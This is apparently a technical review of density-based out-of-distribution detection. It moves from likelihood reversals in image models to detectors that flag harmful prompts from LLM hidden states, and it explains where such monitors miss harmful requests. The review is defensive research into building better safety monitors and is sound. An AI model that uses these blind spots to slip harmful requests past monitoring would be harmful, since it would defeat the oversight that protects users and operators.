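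In common flows, the unchanged and predicted pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. Every predicted pixel therefore has known neighbours, and in almost any picture neighbouring pixels have similar colours. This is why a flow trained only on pictures of clothes could fill in the missing pixels of a handwritten digit. Pictures of house numbers are even easier to fill in because they have large patches of a single colour.

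If this is the cause, a flow that can't rely on neighbouring pixels should be better at ranking familiar images above foreign ones. Kirichenko and colleagues first made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half. This helped only a little, because the early layers encoded information about one half in the other, where later layers could recover it. A different arrangement of the layers made that harder. The flow trained on clothes then gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Narrowing the networks inside each layer had similar effects. Local correlations seem to account for much of the reversal, though some of it remained on the more complex images.

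The training objective alone can't stop a density model from preferring foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of foreign images, there is another density that matches the first on every training image but is arbitrarily high on the foreign ones. This is possible because a tiny ball around a point has almost no volume, so the density there can be very high while using little probability. Both densities fit the training data equally well, and the network's design determines which kind of solution training finds.

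The flows could separate the collections. When the researchers trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it did both. But this training did not carry over to faces, which the flow had not seen. It gave them about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

### Several clusters and one Gaussian

A standard flow maps all training images to a single Gaussian distribution, even when the images form separate groups. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suspected that this creates high density between the groups. They illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. A flow with a single Gaussian gave points in the gap between the clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for points in the clusters. With one Gaussian for each cluster, the average for the gap fell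 to −40.11.

They then trained models on two classes of FashionMNIST, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class its own distant Gaussian. The average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE, so both models assigned the digits a far lower likelihood.

Separating the groups must have done more than give each Gaussian simpler data to describe. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by training a Glow with a single Gaussian on sneakers alone, and the digits scored only 1,595. The separation may have pushed foreign images into the empty space between the groups.

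The method worked less well on photographs. The researchers had to restrict CIFAR-10 to selected clusters from two classes, and even then the improvement for Glow was small. They also chose the number of clusters and assigned the images to them in advance, with help from class labels. This is a serious limitation for prompts, because nobody has a complete list of the groups that safe requests fall into.

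### Model error and thin regions

Zhang and colleagues dispute the 2019 suggestion by Nalisnick and colleagues that images of house numbers lie in dense regions outside the typical set. They argue that impossible points have a true density of zero, and they attribute the higher likelihoods of the house numbers to errors in the fitted models.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) shows how easily a density model can favour atypical data. In its one-dimensional example, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at zero, although zero is highly atypical of the data. The paper also points out that developers usually choose between models by their likelihoods on held-out normal data, which doesn't test the density elsewhere. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typicality test worked well on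 the usual image benchmarks, and concludes that the failures of raw likelihood don't prove the models are badly fitted.

Kamkari and colleagues removed errors of fit from the comparison by drawing new images from a flow trained on FashionMNIST and comparing them with real handwritten digits. The generated images come exactly from the flow's own distribution, but the flow still assigned notably higher likelihoods to the digits. Low likelihood would therefore fail to flag foreign images even if the normal data matched the model exactly.

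Kamkari and colleagues argue that a model can give digits a high density and yet never generate one because the probability in a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and simple images occupy very thin regions. They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, one shaped like a sheet to represent normal data and the other shaped like a thread to represent foreign data. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 along their long directions and 0.0001 across them, and the model puts one thousandth of its probability on the thread. The density at the centre of the thread is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

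The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which data can vary around it, which is two for the sheet and one for the thread. This account also explains why the reversal is one-sided. If the foreign images varied in more directions than the training images, a high density across their region would take up so much probability that the model would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues estimated an image's local dimension under a flow by counting the directions in which a small change to the flow's vector noticeably changes the image. Digits had lower dimensions than clothes, as the account predicts. They then flagged an image if either its likelihood or its local dimension was low. With the flow, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 for CIFAR-10 against faces. These figures somewhat overstate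 how well the method would work in practice, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and an operator would need foreign examples to find that pair.

Model error and thin regions are compatible explanations, because a model that wrongly assigns a little probability to a region can give it a very high density if the region is thin enough. Kamkari and colleagues accept that the model is wrong there. Ranking all the explanations by importance is hard because images of house numbers have low contrast, smooth surfaces and few directions of variation.

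### Density on learned features

Pixels record a lot of detail that has little to do with what an image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained flows on features from EfficientNet, a classifier already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each image became a vector of 1,792 numbers. For a flow trained on CelebA, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.063 on pixels to 0.9999 on features. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.060 to 0.733. The reduction in dimension from 3,072 to 1,792 is too small to explain such large gains.

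The CIFAR-10 result is still poor, since the house number had a higher likelihood than the photograph in more than a quarter of pairs. The features may have helped less on CIFAR-10 because it covers ten kinds of object, whereas CelebA contains only faces. Safe prompts also cover many subjects, so CIFAR-10 is probably the better comparison for them.

The experiments up to 2024 mostly traced the failures to particular models or to raw images. In 2025, Li and colleagues made a broader criticism that also applies to learned features. They argued that a distance in feature space measures whether an image has unusual features, and a generative model measures how common such an image is in the training data, but neither measures the probability that the image came from a different source.

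To test feature distance, the researchers paired each of four ImageNet classifiers with each of three collections of foreign images. The hardest collection, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs of objects outside the classifiers' training classes. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features to separate ImageNet images from foreign ones, and used its error on new images to estimate how much the features overlap. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the groups better.

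Mahalanobis distance did worse than the linear classifier. For the two vision transformers, which are image models designed similarly to language models, dilution by irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the gap. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two methods designed to discount such directions using only normal data, gave little or no improvement on these models.

Larger models made foreign images easier to detect but did not eliminate errors. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the largest of which, a version of DINOv2, had learned from internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear classifier's AUROC for this model was still below 0.95, and the best of six detectors did worse than the linear classifier at every model size. One detector uses the classifier's largest output as its score, with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. It accepted 80% of the foreign images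 with a ResNet-50, a mid-sized older network, and 45% with the largest model.

Their comparison of 54 models suggests one reason why training data matters. Detection based on a classifier's confidence generally improved with its accuracy on ImageNet, but it jumped for models that had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. Those models had already learned features for the "foreign" objects. Language models likewise train on plenty of writing about harm, so their hidden states may well encode the difference between harmful and safe requests. However, a density fitted only to safe prompts could still give that difference too little weight.

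Li and colleagues also trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and found that as the flows fitted faces better, they eventually got worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They then used the error of a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet to detect unfamiliar images. This worked fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, much as the earlier flows could fill in the pixels of unfamiliar digits.

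Adding an "other" category to a classifier helped only with foreign images similar to the examples given for that category. In one test, the normal classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "other" were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### From images to hidden states

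The low-variance explanation applies most directly to language models, because many detectors fit a single Gaussian to hidden states and the second-order formula is exact for a Gaussian. As in the example with 4,096 dimensions, harmful prompts have the higher average likelihood whenever their mean squared Mahalanobis distance is below the number of dimensions. A developer with a sample of harmful prompts can check this condition in minutes.

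The problem of separate clusters also applies to these detectors. The thin-region mechanism, however, requires a model flexible enough to form narrow peaks of density around foreign data. A single Gaussian can't do that because it has only one broad peak, but a deep generative model trained on hidden states could.

The coordinates of a hidden state have no spatial layout, and adjacent ones need not be similar, so the explanation from neighbouring pixels does not apply literally. Kirichenko and colleagues found no reversal on two sets of physics measurements, which also lack a spatial layout, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. But density can depend mainly on properties unrelated to harm. For example, the detector from Feng and colleagues that flagged harmless Swahili conversations did so because of the language.

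The two groups in these image pairs also differ more than harmful and safe prompts do. House numbers and animals are entirely different subjects that a person can tell apart at a glance, while a harmful request often shares its language, format and topic with safe ones. ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD is a closer parallel, because both groups are photographs of everyday objects and only the categories differ. In that comparison, the features contained most of the information needed to separate the groups, but Mahalanobis distance missed much of it because it also counted irrelevant directions.

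## What typicality tests and likelihood ratios repair

After the reversals became known, researchers proposed corrections that keep the density model but change the score. Some flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Others compare an input's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model. The corrections fix the best-known failures, such as the high likelihoods that CIFAR-10 models give to images of house numbers. But on other pairs of image collections, several of them reversed rankings that plain likelihood had got right.

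### Typicality tests

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 checks whether data lie in the typical set, so it treats a very high likelihood as just as suspicious as a very low one. It scores a batch of $M$ inputs by

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\,\right|,$$

where $p$ is the fitted density and $\hat H$ is an estimate of its entropy. The test flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold, whichever side of the entropy the average falls on.

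Neither $\hat H$ nor the threshold requires foreign data. The researchers estimated $\hat H$ as the average negative log-likelihood of the training set, which worked much better than an average over samples from the model. They then drew many random batches of size $M$ from held-out normal data and set the threshold at the value that 99% of those batches scored below.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 14% of two-image batches of digits and every ten-image batch. In both cases, it flagged only 1% or 2% of normal batches.

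Larger batches are easier to classify because the standard deviation of the average log-likelihood shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, while the average gap between foreign and normal inputs stays the same. If the log-likelihoods of foreign inputs are on average one standard deviation above those of normal inputs, with the same spread, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 6% of single inputs, 12% of batches of two, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25.

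Detectors of harmful prompts can rarely use this gain because it requires every input in the batch to come from the same group. That might hold for messages from one attacker's account. In ordinary traffic, one harmful prompt among 24 safe ones shifts the batch average by only 1/25 of the gap between harmful and safe prompts.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) evaluated a typicality test for single images. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 under plain likelihood to 0.845, but lowered the AUROC for CelebA faces from 0.621 to 0.458. The faces tend to have slightly lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, which helps plain likelihood separate them. The typicality test is two-sided, so it ignores the direction of the difference, and the faces scored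 as slightly more typical than the CIFAR-10 images.

### When likelihoods overlap

Larger batches don't help if two collections have the same average likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a case with a Glow model trained on CelebA, which gave almost the same distribution of likelihoods to faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average for the CIFAR images was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for new faces was. So no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

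A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. The typicality test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters. A test that compared the images themselves with the training images, which took more computation, flagged every batch, so the images contained the information needed to separate the groups but the likelihoods didn't.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain these failures with the identity for average likelihood. The average negative log-likelihood of another group $q$ is $H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and the typicality test compares this sum with $H(p)$. A group with a large divergence from $p$ can therefore pass if its entropy is lower than $H(p)$ by about the same amount.

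Two such groups can be far apart, as the example with 4,096 dimensions shows. If we move the narrow harmful cluster, with its standard deviation of 0.9 along each axis, 27.9 units from the centre, its average squared distance from that centre rises from 3,318 to 4,096, the same as for safe prompts. The typicality test now separates the groups no better than chance. Yet their centres are almost 28 standard deviations apart, so a prompt's position along the line joining them would separate the groups perfectly.

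The test also depends on which quantity the designer expects to be typical, and nothing in the normal data determines which quantity will reveal the foreign data. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical when measured by distance from the centre, but typical when measured by the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples.

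### Several statistics at once

One response is to check several measurements. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called DoSE that does this. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states is the number of a system's configurations that share a given value of some measurement.

DoSE uses a trained generative model to compute several statistics for each training input, such as its likelihood and the terms that make up that likelihood. It then fits a one-dimensional density to each statistic by placing a small bump at every observed value and adding the bumps. For a new input, it sums the log densities of the statistics. A low total means the input's statistics are unusual, even if its likelihood is high. Another version uses a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary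 around the usual combinations of statistics.

Morningstar and colleagues justify this with a bound that also explains why single inputs are difficult. Let $p$ be the true density of normal data and $g$ the density that the detector uses. For a batch of $s$ normal inputs, the probability that the average of $-\log g$ differs from $H(p)$ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)^2 + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{Var}_p[\log g(x)]\right).$$

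Ordinary training reduces only the divergence. The variance shrinks as the batch gets larger, but it is not reduced for a single input. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a perfect fit has a divergence of 0 and a variance of 2,048.

A designer could in principle use the bound to choose a statistic, but several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so the researchers combined them. They report that the combination did better on the difficult image pairs than other detectors that use neither labels nor foreign examples.

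The choice of statistics still matters a great deal. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the shifted cluster's mean lies 3 units from the safe mean along one axis, so the coordinate on that axis would be an excellent statistic. A designer who doesn't know the axis could include all 4,096 coordinates. But the product of their one-dimensional densities is the original Gaussian density, so irrelevant directions would dilute the signal again.

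### Dividing by a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA from bacteria that were not in a classifier's training data. They trained a generative model on sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihood detected new bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, a crude statistic that varies widely among bacteria. They found a similar effect in images, where the likelihood from a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels.

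Their correction treats each input $x$ as a background part $x_B$, such as black pixels or common letters, and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the normal data. If the parts are independent, then $\log p(x)=\log p(x_B)+\log p(x_S)$. Suppose a second model $p_0$ describes the background equally well but knows little about the specific patterns. The background terms then cancel in the ratio:

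$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S).$$

The detector flags inputs with a low ratio, and nobody has to divide the input into its parts. The researchers obtained $p_0$ by training a model of the same design on corrupted copies of the normal data, usually with 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys specific patterns but leaves much of the overall composition intact.

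The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The improvement for bacteria was much smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, and the false-alarm rate at 80% recall fell from 66% to 47%. New bacteria were harder to detect the more closely they were related to known ones. The bacteria results are probably a better guide to harmful prompts than the image results, because harmful prompts often share their language and topic with safe ones.

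The method also needs some out-of-distribution data to choose the amount of corruption. Ren and colleagues used datasets separate from the test data, such as NotMNIST when they tested on digits. They show that simulated data can be used instead, but the designer then has to guess what out-of-distribution inputs look like.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a more general reason why ratios work. For a group of inputs $q$ and a background density $r$,

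$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The group's entropy appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels, so simplicity alone no longer gives images a high score.

Cancelling the entropy doesn't guarantee the right ranking, however. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose the background model is a Gaussian with the same centre as the safe prompts and a standard deviation of 1.1. The log-ratio still depends only on distance from the centre and falls as that distance grows, so it ranks prompts exactly as plain density does. It averages about 102 nats for the narrow harmful cluster and 35 for safe prompts, so the harmful prompts still look safer. The ratio fails here because the background model describes the harmful cluster so badly.

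### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with ordinary file compression. They noticed that images that compress to small files tend to get high likelihoods. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

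Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per pixel value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Suppose an animal photograph takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 4.2 bits in a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's gives −0.7 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number. The house number now has the higher alarm score, because the model improves less on the general-purpose compressor. A lossless compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model.

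For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

Whether the method works can depend on the compressor. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.997 with the FLIF format, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Hidden states have no standard compressor, so a developer would have to build a background model for them.

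### The corrections on the same flow

Kim and Yoon compared these approaches using a single type of flow, ResFlow. They also included a method that resembles DoSE, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the density of the flow's internal vector and the compressed file size. The table shows the AUROC for single images.

| Normal images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Background ratio | Complexity | Two statistics |
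|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.800 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.405 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.881 | 0.849 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.341 | 0.992 |

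Every correction greatly improved detection on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. But each also had an AUROC below 0.5 on at least one pair where plain likelihood had been above 0.5. The background ratio fell below 0.5 on two such pairs, and on digits against clothes it took the AUROC from near 1 to near 0. Kim and Yoon used PNG compression and corrupted a fixed 20% of pixels for the background model, so more careful tuning might have helped. But an operator would need foreign examples both to tune a correction and to notice that it had made detection worse.

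VAEs have this problem too. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the likelihood of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, but a background ratio reduced this to 0.546. Likelihood also detected random noise perfectly, but the complexity correction reduced the AUROC to 0.490.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

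Kim and Yoon's own method changes the input before scoring it. They had found that adding noise to foreign images lowers their likelihoods, but which images are foreign isn't known in advance, so the method has to set the amount of noise for each image.

The method uses an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and stores its features for every normal training image. For a new image, the method finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and any stored ones. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to the pixels and computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. Images that resemble nothing in the training set get more noise and thus lower likelihoods.

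This raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.635 to 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against faces. All ten pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.92.

The similarity $\lambda$ seems to explain most of this success. Used alone as a score, without a density model, it matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs. A version that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, also did about as well. In that version, the flow's likelihood can reflect little except how much noise the method chose, which depends on $\lambda$.

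Kim and Yoon don't claim that their method outperforms similarity alone. To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced the real similarities with random values that separated the groups only moderately. With house numbers as normal images and CIFAR-10 as foreign ones, these values had an AUROC of 0.76 alone and 0.82 with the flow. But on this pair the flow's likelihood for the original images had an AUROC of 0.997, so plain likelihood would have been much better than the combination. A developer with good features should probably try a nearest-neighbour score before building a density model around it.

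### Ratios for text and hidden states

With text, a general language model can serve as the background. A developer fine-tunes a copy of it on safe prompts, then compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token $x_t$ after the preceding tokens $x_{<t}$:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

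A rare drug name that both models give a probability of one in 10,000 greatly lowers the plain likelihood but doesn't change the score. Common words also cancel when both models predict them equally well. Ren and colleagues had suggested splitting text into a background part, made up of frequent function words, and a semantic part, made up of the remaining words.

The likelihood ratio still measures how closely a request resembles the prompts used for fine-tuning. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' questions. A request for a sonnet will probably get a low ratio even though it is harmless. A question about how to pass the bank's identity checks as someone else may get a high ratio because it uses the same vocabulary as ordinary customers' questions.

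Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to hidden states. Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for classifiers, with a Gaussian for each class and a background Gaussian for all the classes together. A developer who has safe prompts without classes can fit one Gaussian to them and another to the hidden states of general text. The score is the difference between the two squared distances,

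$$d_{\text{safe}}(x)^2 - d_{\text{background}}(x)^2 ,$$

which equals −2 times the log of the likelihood ratio between the Gaussians, plus a constant. Directions in which safe prompts and general text vary in the same way cancel, so in principle the subtraction reduces the dilution by irrelevant axes.

How much the subtraction helps depends on what the background contains. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose 10% of the background is harmful prompts from the shifted cluster. Along the shifted axis, the background then has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1.81 instead of 1. The contributions of the other 4,095 axes cancel exactly. With perfectly fitted Gaussians, the AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.98 without any labelled harmful prompts. If the background had no extra variation along the shifted axis, the subtraction would not single out that axis.

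In practice, errors in the covariance matrix estimated from 100,000 background prompts would hide most of this gain. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues saw little or no improvement from relative Mahalanobis distance on vision transformers, though another possible reason is that their background came only from normal data.

### Narrow and shifted clusters again

This comparison of the scores uses the two harmful clusters from the 4,096-dimensional example. The figures are AUROCs, calculated assuming exact knowledge of every distribution a score uses.

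| Score | Narrow cluster (standard deviation 0.9) | Shifted cluster (3 units along one axis) |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Typicality of a single prompt | about 1 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the narrow cluster's density to the safe density | about 1 | 0.47 |
| Ratio of the shifted cluster's density to the safe density | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The typicality test easily detects the narrow cluster, whose average squared distance is 8.6 standard deviations below that of safe prompts, so even a single prompt stands out. The shifted cluster's average is only a tenth of a standard deviation above that of safe prompts. To catch 90% of batches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would need batches of about 1,500 prompts, all from that cluster. On single prompts, it does slightly worse than flagging low density because it ignores whether a distance is above or below the safe average.

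The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the shifted cluster is $3x_1-4.5$, where $x_1$ is the coordinate on the shifted axis. The ratio reaches 0.98 because the terms for all the other axes cancel, leaving only the coordinate on which this cluster differs from safe prompts. The same score can't detect the narrow cluster, whose average on that axis is the same as for safe prompts. A ratio that used a mixture of both harmful clusters would catch both, but the developer would need examples of each.

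### Which ratio measures harm

A detector can flag a prompt when the likelihood ratio $p(x\mid\text{harmful})/p(x\mid\text{safe})$ exceeds a threshold. If both distributions are known, no other detector with the same false positive rate has a higher recall. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in 1933.

Flagging any region causes some false alarms and catches some harmful prompts, so an operator should flag the regions that catch the most harmful prompts for each false alarm. Suppose three regions of hidden-state space have the same volume. Region A contains 1% of safe prompts and 30% of harmful ones, region B contains 0.5% and 2%, and region C contains 0.5% and 0.5%. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of safe prompts can flag either A or both B and C. Flagging A catches 30% of harmful prompts, while flagging B and C catches 2.5%.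 A density detector would flag B and C, because safe prompts are rarer in each of them than in A.

The background ratios replace $p(x\mid\text{harmful})$ with other densities, so they don't compare harmful prompts with safe ones. Using a model trained on corrupted safe prompts cancels the effect of surface statistics that survive the corruption, such as the frequency of common words. Using a model of general text cancels the effect of whatever safe prompts share with other writing. With either model, a harmless prompt can get a high alarm score because it is off-topic or unusual in style.

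Unlabelled traffic from real users is a more interesting background, because it contains some harmful prompts. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is harmful and the rest has the same distribution as the safe reference set, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{traffic}}(x)}{p(x\mid\text{safe})} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{safe})}.$$

This ratio rises with the ideal ratio, so it ranks prompts in the same order. But the condition on the rest of the traffic is hard to meet. For example, if the traffic includes a language that the reference set lacks, the ratio will also flag harmless prompts in that language. And when $\pi$ is small, the harmful prompts barely change the density of the traffic, so small errors in either model can outweigh their effect.

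Fitting a density to harmful prompts avoids both difficulties, but the resulting likelihood ratio is a classifier. By Bayes' rule, any classifier that correctly estimates the probability of harm ranks prompts in the same order as this ratio. If the activations $x$ of safe and harmful prompts follow Gaussians with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_h$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the ratio depends on $x$ only through the weighted sum $(\mu_h-\mu_s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. Detectors trained on labelled harmful prompts often learn a weighted sum of this kind without fitting either density.

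The harmful examples must be numerous as well as relevant. Suppose the developer knows everything about the shifted cluster except its mean, which they estimate from the examples. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected AUROC is about 0.82 with 100 harmful examples and 0.96 with 1,000.

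## Deep generative models trained on hidden states

Researchers have begun to train deep generative models on activations, because these models can fit clusters and curved shapes that a single Gaussian misses. A better fit removes one source of error, but the model will still assign high likelihood to harmful prompts in regions where they are common.

### The Generative Latent Prior

In February 2026, Luo, Feng and colleagues introduced the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model of residual-stream vectors, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They fed web pages from FineWeb to Llama models with one and eight billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer of each (layer 7 of the smaller model and layer 15 of the larger). They kept every token except the special marker at the start of each document, one billion tokens in total. Each vector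 has 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger.

GLP models each token's vector separately, without using the neighbouring vectors. Each vector still contains some context, because the language model's attention has already mixed in information from earlier words.

The training method is called flow matching. After rescaling the activations to mean 0 and variance 1, the researchers mix each activation $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

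$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon .$$

The noise level $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $t=0$ the activation is intact, and at $t=1$ only noise remains. The straight path from one to the other has velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, and a network $\hat u$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture. Its loss is the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat u(z_t,t)-(\epsilon - z_0)\bigr\|^2 .$$

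To generate a new activation, GLP starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocities back to $t=0$ in small steps.

Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on the smaller Llama. The loss, averaged over coordinates, closely followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the distance to 0.52, the estimated floor. A floor exists because many different activations could have produced the same noisy mixture. The largest version used about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. If the rescaled coordinates were independent Gaussians, even a perfect model would have a loss of $\pi/2$, or 1.57, so GLP has learned a lot about how the coordinates vary together.

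### How well it fits

To check the fit, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. With means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$ for the real and generated sets, this is

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

They also measured the distance for a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. The autoencoder had an easier task because it started from real activations, while GLP started from noise. The first column of numbers gives the distance between two sets of real activations, which comes from sampling alone.

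| Language model | Two real sets | GLP samples | Autoencoder reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 to 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

GLP had a lower Fréchet distance than the autoencoder on both models, although on the larger one its distance was still more than twice the sampling error. Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score almost perfectly. These figures therefore don't show that GLP describes activations better than the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance.

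In a second, more informative test, the researchers mixed real activations half and half with noise, used GLP to remove the noise, and put the results back into the larger Llama. Llama's prediction loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. GLP was trained on activations from the base model, but it also worked on the instruction-tuned version, where the loss rose by 0.086 (0.222 for the autoencoder). This transfer test also used web text and skipped special tokens, so it provides little evidence about chat prompts, where many detectors read the activation at a formatting marker.

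Direct comparisons between flexible models and Gaussians are rare. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, compared the two on a related task: predicting a model's average activation over its answer from its activations on the prompt. They trained a Gaussian model and a flow-matching model on 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. On new prompts from the same source, the Gaussian's predictions were slightly better by a standard measure of error. On two other sets of prompts, the flow-matching model's were better by 2% to 3%. They predicted behaviours such as deception with classifiers trained on labelled answers, and did not use the density as a warning signal.

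### Exact likelihood and denoising loss

A Gaussian's log-density takes one formula to compute. For GLP, an exact value requires following the activation along the learned velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$ and recording how much the flow stretches the space around it:

$$\log p(z_0) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_1;0,I) + \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\right)dt .$$

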